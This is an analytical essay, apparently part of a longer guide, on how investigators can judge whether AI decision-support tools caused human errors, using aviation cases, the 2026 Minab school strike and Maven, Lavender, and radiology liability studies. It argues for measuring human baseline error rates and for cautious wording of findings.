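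The single delayed attempt is weak statistical evidence. Two of the seven pilots who turned immediately towards runway 13 also failed, so one failure would be unsurprising even if the delay made no difference. The aircraft's rate of descent is stronger evidence that the delay mattered. According to the airline's checklist, an A320 without engines loses about 1,600 feet a minute at its best gliding speed. In 35 seconds it would lose more than 900 feet, enough height to glide more than two miles.

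The 35-second delay is also an assumption. Sullenberger took control about 12 seconds after the bird strike, and about a minute after the strike he told controllers that he didn't think he could reach LaGuardia. More attempts with delays such as 10, 20 and 30 seconds would have shown when a return became impossible. For a tool that gives advice in an emergency, an investigator should test how long people need to understand the problem as well as how long they need to carry out the solution.

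The same tests produced a clearer baseline for the landing on the water. To certify the A320 for ditching, engineers had assumed that it would descend at about half a degree below level. Sullenberger hit the river at 3.4 degrees, which contributed to the damage. When investigators asked pilots to aim for half a degree in the simulator, the pilots came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees in 11 of 12 usable attempts. An Airbus test pilot made the only shallower landing, using a special technique of levelling off just above the water at high speed. Sullenberger's steep landing was therefore normal for a trained pilot, and the engineers had assumed an angle that hardly any pilot could achieve.

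### Untested assumptions about the 737 MAX

The safety board found a more serious assumption of this kind in the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a wrong reading from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS moves the aircraft's tail surface itself, so it is not decision support, but Boeing relied on pilots to correct it if it went wrong.

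In its September 2019 report on the assumptions behind the aircraft's safety assessment, the board criticised how Boeing had tested that reliance. Boeing had put pilots in a simulator and moved the tail surface as MCAS would. It had not simulated the sensor failure that could set MCAS off, so the test pilots dealt only with an unwanted nose-down movement. The accident crews also had a shaking control column and warnings that their speed and height readings disagreed, all from the same failure. They didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. The board recommended that safety assessments consider every alert a failure can produce and how those alerts together affect pilots.

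In effect, Boeing had measured a human baseline for an easier task than the one the crews would face. A hospital would make the same mistake if it showed radiologists one scan in a quiet room to test whether they overrule a wrong AI result.

Only three crews are known to have faced the real failure, and two of them crashed. The other crew was flying the Indonesian aircraft the day before it crashed, and landed safely. If only 1 crew in 100 would fail to cope, the chance of at least two failures among three crews would be about 0.03%. This calculation assumes that no other crew dealt with the failure unnoticed. Three cases are far too few to estimate the actual rate, but they show that it was probably not close to zero.

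### An experiment with an unaided group

None of these investigations compared people who had a faulty adviser with people who had none. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did so in a 1999 paper, *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students did a simplified flying task in a simulator, which included watching gauges and responding to certain readings. Some had an automated aid that prompted them when a gauge needed attention, and the others had to notice for themselves. The aid was sometimes wrong, although the gauges were always correct.

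When the aid failed to give a prompt, students who had it missed about 41% of the events, compared with about 3% of the same events for students without it. The formula for the bounds gives a probability of at least 93% that the aid caused a given miss by a student who had it. Students also followed wrong prompts when the gauges in front of them showed something different.

The minimum is so high because the task was easy without help, and anyone watching the gauges would usually see the change. Students with the aid showed automation bias by relying on its silence. The result is less relevant to tasks that people often get wrong alone, such as finding a very thin bleed. The participants were also students. Trained pilots might check the gauges more often, or might have learned from long experience to trust the aid even more.

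### What routine flights add

Airlines have two main ways to find out how often crews make an error on flights that end normally, which accident files don't cover. In a *line operations safety audit*, trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record the crew's errors and how the crew handles them. Airlines also analyse the data that aircraft record automatically.

Suppose a crew sets the wrong altitude on the autopilot and nearly hits another aircraft. If observers saw the same slip on 30 of 600 ordinary flights, the baseline rate for making it is 5%. If the crews corrected 27 of the 30, the baseline rate for making the slip and failing to correct it is 0.5%. An investigator who wants to know whether a new warning display led the crew to overlook the slip needs the second rate. An accident file doesn't contain either rate.

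Routine monitoring has already revealed a problem with a spoken TCAS warning, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which told pilots to climb or descend more slowly. Between 2001 and 2005, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found that an unexpectedly large number of pilots did the opposite. Some who should have reduced their climb began to climb faster. Any one of these incidents, viewed alone, would have looked like a pilot's mistake, but when many pilots make the same mistake, the wording of the warning is a more likely cause. Version 7.1 of TCAS changed the warning to "Level off, level off".

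Routine data also show how much the choice of denominator matters. Aircraft had one encounter every 61 flight hours in the American airspace model, compared with one every 432 in the European model. Without TCAS, the chance that an encounter ended in a near-collision was almost the same, at 0.30% and 0.28% respectively. Near-collisions were therefore about seven times as frequent per flight hour in the American model. An investigator who compared a tool's record in the United States with a European baseline per flight hour would wrongly blame the tool for the effect of more frequent encounters.

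Observation works best for common errors. An error that observers never see on 600 flights could still happen as often as 1 flight in 200. Observers would probably never see a crew lose its speed readings in an ice cloud, so investigators need simulators for such rare failures.

Once every aircraft has a tool, ordinary flights no longer show how crews manage without it. The United States has required TCAS, a collision-warning system, on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats since the end of 1993. Monitoring can show how often today's crews follow its advisories, but their error rate without it has to be measured in simulation.

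## Military targeting: misidentified targets and the Minab school strike

No military publishes data on air strikes like the data available in aviation, where investigators can simulate the same encounter with and without a warning and airlines count the errors crews make on ordinary flights. After a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, unnamed American officials first blamed human error, and others later described heavy reliance on AI. Neither group said how often people misidentify targets without AI, and existing figures could put the rate anywhere from about 1 strike in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

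### From an intelligence record to a strike

The US military picks fixed targets, such as bases and depots, long before it attacks them. The table combines two accounts of this process. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on interviews with former military leaders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* retells a Los Angeles Times report.

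| Step | What people do | How they could notice that a base has become a school |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Analysts enter the site in a central database | By updating the entry |
| Target list | A regional command adds the site to its list, which military lawyers review | By checking the entry against other sources |
| Vetting (optional) | Analysts check the intelligence behind the entry | By looking for evidence of a new use |
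| Final review | Reviewers look at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike | By comparing new satellite images with old ones |
| Decision | A commander sets priorities and approves the strike | By hearing a doubt that someone has passed on |

The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its data by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Pentagon also keeps a *no-strike list* of protected sites such as hospitals and schools.

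AI is used mainly after the first step, through the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition software labels possible targets on the map, and people confirm the labels. Maven can also rank the aircraft or weapons available for a strike. During the Iran war, it used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to summarise documents.

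Accounts differ on how much of a role Maven plays in choosing targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials insist Maven does not independently select or remove targets. Albergotti's sources say that the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, not sites that have been on file for years. Some of this disagreement may be about wording, because if Maven ranked a list that people had compiled, one reporter might call the result AI-generated and another might not.

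On any of these accounts, Maven could have contributed in two of the ways described earlier, by passing on wrong data and by changing how quickly the decision was made and how it was checked. Maven cannot correct the central database, so it can base a recommendation on an outdated entry without having caused the error.

Maven also reduces the number of people involved in targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 matched the performance of the team of more than 2,000 used during the invasion of Iraq. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but gives no error rates. A smaller team may work as fast but be less likely to include someone who knows that a building has become a school.

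### What happened at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood inside the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been part of the base, but the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than ten years before the strike. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the events of the day. Bombs began to fall on Tehran around 9:40 on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Teachers in Minab telephoned parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. Explosions hit at least five buildings in the compound while parents were still arriving.

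Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. It puts the death toll at 157 to 168.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

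### How the official explanation changed

On 11 March, Turse wrote in *Pentagon Report* (2026) that a US military "targeting error" had led to the strike. The same day, in an article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Washington Post quoted unnamed people who gave two explanations. One said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said there was an arms depot in the area, but didn't know whether the missiles had missed it or officials had mistaken the school for it.

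The New York Times also reported that day that unnamed officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes that passage but also attributes a different account to Central Command's preliminary assessment, in which the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Gizmodo, also citing the Times, reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command. Investigators did not yet fully understand how that had happened when the officials called AI an unlikely cause in March.

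A week later, Albergotti's sources, most of them unnamed, blamed the people who compile target lists. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database.

The Los Angeles Times later reported that one analyst had noticed the changes. According to The Decoder's summary, the analyst recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the central database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. About four months after the strike, an unnamed American official gave the Associated Press a similar account and said that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

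In July, CNN's sources described a different failure. They said senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* summarises that report and a second one, in which CNN's sources said the military had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a major strike.

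If both accounts are right, commanders knew that some of their data was old but not that this entry was wrong. A general warning like that is a reason to order more checks, but it doesn't show which of a thousand targets to remove.

In September, Bloomberg published the most detailed account so far, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists the failures they described: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. EconoTimes reports that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. It also reports that some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on proposed target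 lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts.

By then, officials had held the findings for months. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, the general in charge of the inquiry submitted a first version in April and Central Command kept it. Lawmakers demanded its release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). News broke on 15 October that the Pentagon planned to wait until after the November elections (Common Dreams, 2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*). As of 23 October, the Pentagon had neither published the report nor announced a release date.

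Outsiders can check the satellite images, the names of the dead and Cooper's testimony. But the accounts of the 2019 note, the ignored warnings, Maven's recommendation and the staff's overconfidence all come from anonymous sources. Several seem to have had access to the inquiry, which makes them better informed than the officials of early March. They may also have reasons to blame the software or one another.

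### Does "human error" clear the software?

According to the March accounts, people classified the site as military, and nobody corrected the record after it became a school. That is good evidence that AI did not create the mistake, but it doesn't show that the same record would have led to the same strike without Maven. In the earlier dosing example, a nurse entered the wrong weight, but the software's recommendation still seems to have changed what the doctor ordered.

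Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it could have compared satellite images or found the school with an internet search. He may be right, but that would show only that the military missed a chance to prevent the error by using AI better. The relevant comparison is between the process the military used and the one it would have used without Maven.

That process would have been slower, and at Minab a delay could have saved the children even if nobody had corrected the record. State media announced the closure of schools at 10:15 that morning, so a missile that arrived a day later would probably have destroyed an empty building.

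An investigator needs to know whether the site would have been among the first day's targets without Maven. CSIS says the 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours were ten times as many as was possible before Maven, which implies about 100 targets without it. Kane and Chaudhry say only that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which could mean nearly 500. If a slower command had picked its first targets at random from the same 1,000, the chance of including the school would have been 10% with 100 targets and just under 50% with nearly 500.

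But commands don't pick targets at random. A fixed military compound that has been on file for years is the kind of target a slow process has ready first, so the true chance that it would be picked could be much higher. The Pentagon presumably has the site's ranking from before Maven processed the list, which would help settle this.

### Does "AI involvement" convict it?

According to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site, and staff trusted it too much and spent minutes on work that had taken their predecessors hours. Even if all of this is true, an investigator can't conclude that Maven caused the strike unless they show that people working without it would have caught the outdated record.

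There is some reason to doubt that reviewers with more time would have caught the error. The building passed several reviews without anyone correcting its entry. The only known note about the change to the building was in a tool that the people choosing targets did not consult, so extra hours spent on the central database would not have revealed it. Albergotti's sources also say that reviewers who did not compare current photographs with older ones would have had little reason to suspect anything.

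American forces have also made almost the same mistake without AI. On 7 May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases meant to prevent such a strike still showed it at its old address. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the location and tried to raise the alarm before the attack.

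Haste can cause similar damage when no software is involved. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without the usual briefing and did not have the list.

These cases show that an unaided process can fail in this way, but not how often, because nobody has counted the stale records that reviewers caught in time. Satellite images of the Minab site showed walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Before Maven, a reviewer with an hour and an internet connection might well have found it, if reviewers then made such checks.

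The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. An investigator can learn very little from this, because decision support always leaves the final decision to a person.

Other checks changed shortly before the war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which worked to prevent civilian deaths. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike list, and that everyone knew the list was out of date. According to Bloomberg, specialists in civilian harm did not assess the Minab site before the strike. ProPublica reports that in 2025 officials also stalled a wider plan to reduce civilian deaths.

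An unnamed former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of these changes. Current and former staff of the civilian-harm programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented the casualties, though it could have made a difference. Because the cuts and the wider use of Maven came close together, comparing civilian deaths before and after can't separate their effects.

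### What evidence would decide

The date someone approved the site as a target may be the most useful fact. If a commander approved it before Central Command began using Maven, the software can't have caused the original misidentification, though it could still have moved the site up the target list or made a second review less likely. If the site first became a target because Maven recommended it, the case against the software is much stronger.

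Investigators also need to know how often reviewers used to catch such records. They can estimate this by having two teams check the same old target list separately. Suppose one team finds 12 entries that have become civilian sites and the other finds 10, with 6 entries found by both. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, so it seems to catch about 60% of stale records and miss 40%. The whole list would then contain about 20 stale records (12 × 10 / 6). The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every stale record is equally easy to spot. If some are nearly impossible to find, both teams will miss them and the true miss rate will be higher than 40%.

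Time records would show whether Maven replaced any real checking. In 2024 Bloomberg quoted a senior targeting officer's estimate that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Neither is long enough to study years of satellite photographs, so speeding up the final approval may have reduced accuracy only a little. Cutting the earlier work on target lists from hours to minutes could have reduced it far more, depending on what people did in those hours.

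Finally, the military could run a blinded re-decision like the one described earlier for radiologists. Minab itself is now too well known, so investigators would have to use other sites that changed from military to civilian use and hide them among ordinary targets. They could test the software and the staff cuts together by giving the same site to four groups of 20 teams. Suppose these numbers of teams approve the strike:

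| | No civilian-harm specialist | With a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| **Without Maven** | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| **With Maven** | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

In teams without a specialist, the probability that Maven caused a given wrong approval would be between 22% and 33%. In teams that use Maven, the probability that the specialist's absence caused it would be at least 72%. On these invented numbers, the staff cuts would be a much more likely cause than the software, but real results could just as easily show the opposite.

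This test would have to use the version of the software that ran on 28 February, because if today's version flagged the school, that would show only that later fixes work. Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian.

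### Recognising a tank is not recognising a school

In the best-known comparison between Maven and people, from the same 2024 Bloomberg report, analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects such as tanks about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow.

These error rates, 40% and 16%, can't give a meaningful minimum probability of causation for Minab. The formula would produce (40 − 16)/40, or 60%, but nobody mistook the building for something else in a photograph. The military knew exactly where it was and had the wrong information about who used it.

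The figures also compare the software alone with people alone, but in a real strike people use the software and can reject its labels. Failing to spot a tank usually means that nobody attacks it. A wrongful strike requires someone to see a target that isn't there, and the published figures don't give a rate for that mistake. The figures are also nearly three years old, and CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since.

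### What the Iraq figures imply

A better baseline would be the share of strikes that hit the wrong target when no AI was used. There are two very different estimates of a related number from the war against Islamic State in Iraq.

By late 2017 the American-led coalition had carried out more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq and acknowledged that 89 of them, about 0.6%, had killed civilians. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited strike sites in northern Iraq and published the results in the New York Times Magazine that November as *The Uncounted*. Of the 103 strikes in their main sample, about one in five had killed civilians, 31 times the coalition's rate.

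The coalition reached its figure by assessing claims mostly from its own records and video, whereas Khan and Gopal interviewed survivors and local officials. Their sample covered only a few areas, all of which Islamic State had held, so the rate for the whole country could be lower, but sampling can hardly explain such a large gap between the two figures.

An investigator who compared rates measured by different methods could blame AI for the whole difference between them. Suppose a field team surveys the AI-assisted strikes in Iran and finds that 20% killed civilians. The minimum probability that the new process caused a given deadly strike would be 97% if the baseline were the coalition's 0.6%, but zero if it were the rate from the field survey in Iraq.

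These figures count all strikes that killed civilians, including those that hit the intended fighters and also killed civilians nearby, so misidentification is only one cause. In 2021 Khan analysed the Pentagon's own casualty assessments for the New York Times and found that misidentification played a part in 17% of the incidents the military had accepted as credible, and that these incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, has put the share at roughly half for American operations in Afghanistan. Khan and Gopal found no Islamic State target near about half of the deadly strikes they surveyed.

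These are shares of harmful incidents, so they can't serve as error rates until someone multiplies them by the share of strikes that did harm:

| | Military's own records | Field survey |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes that killed civilians | 0.6% | About 20% |
| Share of those that involved a wrong target | 17% | About 50% |
| Wrong targets that killed civilians, per 1,000 strikes | About 1 | About 100 |

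The result is rough because the 17% includes incidents in Syria and some in which civilians were only injured, and failing to find a militant target months later doesn't prove there was none. Many of the strikes in Iraq also supported troops in battle, when commanders have much less time to plan than they had for the first day in Iran, so the baseline for planned strikes on fixed sites could be lower than either figure.

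Still, even at the lowest rate in the table, a process without AI would be expected to make about one fatal misidentification in 1,000 strikes, with a 63% chance of at least one. Minab, as a single known error among the first day's 1,000 targets, is therefore weak evidence that Maven raised the error rate. Nobody knows how many other errors there were, so it is equally weak evidence that Maven did not raise the rate.

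### Lavender's 10%

The most widely quoted error rate for a military AI system comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine, working with the Israeli news site Local Call, described a system called Lavender that scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects, and that the army approved its wide use after checking a sample of several hundred of its identifications by hand and finding about 90% correct.

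According to the officers, people then spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man who had nothing to do with Hamas.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements.

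If the officers are right, 10% of the people Lavender marked were not militants. The share of strikes that killed the wrong person could differ, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. More importantly, the officers gave no comparable figure for lists that people compiled without Lavender. If analysts working by hand would also have been wrong about 10% of the people they chose, the minimum probability that Lavender caused a given misidentification is zero, but if they would have been wrong about 2%, it is 80%.

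The number of names matters as well as the error rate. If the 10% rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Analysts working by hand would probably never have considered most of them, however accurate they were.

### Why these rates are so hard to measure

Some of the evidence exists but is secret. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) lists an evaluation of how the Pentagon's satellite-imagery agency had integrated Maven. The evaluation was completed less than three weeks before the strike, and the whole report is classified. Senior members of the House committee that oversees the military said they lacked a clear picture of how it was using AI in Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. Central Command restricted the Minab interviews to a few officers, CNN's sources said, so even commanders still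 ordering strikes could not learn from them.

Other evidence was never collected. Researchers at Columbia Law School and the Center for Civilians in Conflict examined 228 American investigations of civilian harm between 2002 and 2015 and found that investigators had visited the site in only about 16% of them. Minab drew attention because more than a hundred children died in a building visible in satellite imagery. If the same outdated record had led to a strike on an empty school, the targeting error would have been identical but might never have been counted.

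The error rate also depends on who counts as a civilian, and people disagree about that. Children, as in the Minab case, are civilians whatever their parents do, but the status of some people marked by Lavender is less clear. Abraham's sources said the system sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers because their behaviour resembled that of militants. An army that counts a Hamas-run police force as part of the enemy will report a lower error rate than an observer who counts its officers as civilians. An investigator should apply the same definition to strikes with and without the tool, and preferably calculate both rates under each definition.

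A faster process changes which targets a command considers, as well as how many. The first 100 targets on a list are probably the ones analysts know best, while the next 900 may include sites nobody has looked at for years. If Maven's list has a higher error rate than an older, shorter one, the extra targets may simply have been harder, just as a hospital may use its software on the most difficult scans. To separate Maven's effect from the difficulty of the targets, an investigator would compare the first 100 targets on each list, then ask whether anyone would have attacked the other 900 without Maven. The whole campaign included 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and nobody has said how many of those targets an older process would have reached.

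## Writing the finding when the human error rate is uncertain or unknown

Investigators of the Minab strike may never learn how often targeting staff without Maven would miss an outdated record, but they still have to report what Maven did. Most investigators of AI incidents are in a similar position. They can write a useful finding without knowing the human error rate if they claim no more than the evidence supports.

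### Four findings and the evidence they need

An investigator can choose from a few set wordings and decide what evidence each one needs before seeing the results:

| Finding | Evidence it needs | Example from the earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation took part in the decision | Records showing that the person saw it, or that it changed the procedure, before the decision | The radiologist opened the AI's "normal" result before signing her report |
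| It could have contributed to the error | Also a way it could have led to the error, and signs that some people get such a case right without it | 9 of 20 radiologists found the missed breast cancer when they read the mammogram without the AI's low score |
| It probably caused the error | A minimum probability of causation above 50%, or strong evidence of what this person would have done alone | The doctor replaced a correct dose within six seconds of seeing the wrong one |
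| Whether it caused the error cannot be determined | An account of what the investigator looked for and could not find | Nobody knows whether a pharmacist would have stopped the overdose |

Of these findings, logs alone can support only "took part", which does not establish whether the person would have made the same error without the AI.

"Could have contributed" is a weaker claim than "contributing factor", which in aviation means something that made the accident more likely. Investigators shouldn't automatically choose the weaker wording when the evidence is thin. If nearly all unaided readers miss a tumour, the investigator should write that the recommendation probably did not cause the miss.

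Some results support a finding stronger than "could have contributed" but weaker than "probably caused". For the earlier panel of 40 radiologists, the investigator can write that the advice made the error more likely, and give the minimum probability of causation (50%) with its interval (11% to 72%).

"Cannot be determined" should apply to one question, not to the whole incident. In the dosing case, the investigator can't say what a pharmacist would have done, but can say that a wrong weight produced the wrong recommendation. "Cannot be determined" also differs from "we found no evidence that the software contributed", which many readers will take as clearing the software even if nobody looked for evidence.

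An uncertain human baseline may still support a finding. If the investigator knows the error rate with the tool, *a*, in cases like this one, but not the human baseline, *h*, the bounds on the probability of causation imply that the tool probably caused the error if *h* is below *a*/2, and probably did not if *h* is above 1 − *a*/2. For example, if 80% of radiologists miss a certain bleed after the tool wrongly reports "normal", the thresholds are 40% and 60%. If the unaided miss rate in studies of similar bleeds ranges from 5% to 25%, the investigator can write "probably caused". If it ranges from 20% to 70%, neither conclusion is justified, but the investigator can publish the two thresholds so that anyone who later measures the baseline can complete the finding.

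### A model paragraph for a case with no baseline

Suppose the hospital in the missed-bleed case has its server logs but no record of how its radiologists perform alone. The investigator hides the scan among others and sends the set to three outside radiologists, two of whom report the bleed. The finding could read:

> The software wrongly reported the scan as normal at 02:14. The radiologist opened that result a minute later and then signed a normal report, so the recommendation was part of her decision. It could have contributed to the missed bleed, because two of three radiologists who read the scan without seeing the software's result or knowing the outcome reported the bleed. We cannot determine whether she would have missed the bleed without the software, because the hospital has never measured how often its radiologists miss such bleeds unaided and has no reading she made before seeing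 the result. A larger blinded reading could help answer the question. These findings concern causes, not whether anyone met their duties.

Three readers are enough to show that a radiologist can find this bleed without help, but one miss in three is compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from 1% to 91%.

A shorter summary might say that the AI missed the bleed, "leading to" a delayed diagnosis. The phrase "leading to" implies that the radiologist would have found the bleed without the software, which nobody has shown. "The radiologist failed to correct the AI" has a similar problem because it implies that she noticed an error.

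### How error rates change judgements of blame

Many readers will turn a causal finding into a judgement about blame, and the error rates printed beside it can affect that judgement. In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment on this in the journal NEJM AI. They asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist. Of these, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

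| What the jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the bleed case, but jurors judged it more harshly if the AI had flagged the bleed. Telling them that half of the AI's alarms were false removed that effect. In the cancer case, telling jurors the AI's error rates lowered the figures by only about 6 or 7 percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to assume AI is perfect, and have more sympathy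 for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn it isn't.

These were the AI's error rates, and no group learned how often radiologists miss such a bleed without AI. Even if only 1% of the software's "normal" results are wrong, radiologists working alone might miss 5% of the bleeds the software missed, or they might miss 95%. The software would be a likely cause of a miss that followed its advice in the first case, but not in the second.

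The 1% is also less impressive than it sounds. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans contain a bleed, and the software flags 10 of those 20 and raises 10 false alarms. Half of its alarms are false, and 10 of its 980 "normal" results, about 1%, are wrong. Software that misses half of all bleeds could therefore produce both of the rates jurors heard.

The jurors decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, which is a question about fault. When the AI had correctly flagged the bleed, its advice is unlikely to have misled the radiologist into missing it. An investigator who publishes a tool's error rates should label them clearly and state the human baseline beside them, or say that it is unknown.

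In a 2026 *Nature Health* study, Bernstein and colleagues returned to the bleed case to test whether it mattered how the radiologist had used the AI, which again flagged the bleed. Some of the 282 jurors read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag. The others read that the radiologist looked twice, first without the AI and then with it, and saw no bleed either time. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist looked once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when the radiologist looked twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the preprint's counts give 41%.

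The study did not explore the jurors' reasons. They may have seen the second look as extra care, or taken the first reading as proof that the bleed was hard to see. But a recorded first reading won't always help the radiologist. If she reported the bleed at first and dropped it after the AI returned "normal", the record would show that she abandoned a correct reading. *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (AJMC, 2026) points out that nobody knows whether reading twice reduces liability when the AI also misses the abnormality. Reading twice also takes longer, and in the same article Bernstein leaves it to each practice to weigh the extra time.

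### Objections to requiring a baseline

If investigators could not find against a tool without a baseline human error rate, the hospital and the software maker would both have a reason not to measure one. The patient does not have the hospital's old records or the software maker's test data to establish it independently.

This is a good objection to treating a missing baseline as a point in the tool's favour. Investigators can reduce the incentive by stating who could have collected the data and whether anyone asked for it. Courts can go further. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), requires a court to presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it has.

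Others object that an officer can breach a duty to verify regardless of the average error rate. If the rules require him to compare a target with a recent photograph and he doesn't, he has broken them even if officers using the software make fewer mistakes overall. This is right about fault, and an investigator can report the breach without a baseline. But to find that the breach caused the harm, the investigator also has to estimate what the check would have revealed. If comparing photographs exposes 60% of outdated records, the check would have had a 60% chance of stopping a typical wrong strike based on one. If the photographs were too old to show the change, the check would have made no difference.

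A tool can also repeat one error at many sites, whereas human errors are usually more scattered. Suppose an AI image reader wrongly reports "normal" for bleeds scanned on one model of scanner, and 200 hospitals each see five such cases a year. Radiologists would miss 20% of these bleeds on their own, but 60% after seeing the wrong result. Each hospital would then have about three misses a year instead of one, which could be mistaken for chance, but the 200 hospitals together would have about 600 misses instead of 200.

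The maker should fix such a flaw as soon as someone reproduces it, without waiting for a baseline. Investigators still need the baseline to work out how many of the 600 misses the flaw caused. When the failure recurs, the baseline is easier to measure because investigators can pool the affected scans and give them to unaided readers. An investigator at one hospital should therefore ask the maker whether other sites have reported the same failure.

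Finally, software can fail in ways that people don't. Image-reading software might report a bleed as normal because the hospital changed its file format, which wouldn't confuse a radiologist. But the radiologist could miss the same bleed for another reason, so an unusual software failure doesn't prove that the software caused the radiologist's error. People also make some mistakes that look typical of machines, such as relying on an outdated address, which led to the Belgrade embassy bombing.

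If people almost never make a certain error without the tool, the tool very probably caused the error. Showing that the error is this rare takes some evidence, but not much. For example, if 20 unaided radiologists all find the bleed, the human miss rate is probably below 14%.

### Who bears the uncertainty

Safety investigators don't award damages, so they don't need to decide which side loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. They can recommend a precaution because a tool *could* have contributed. If a second reading of head scans costs little, a 20% chance that the software is causing readers to miss findings may be reason enough to restore the second reading.

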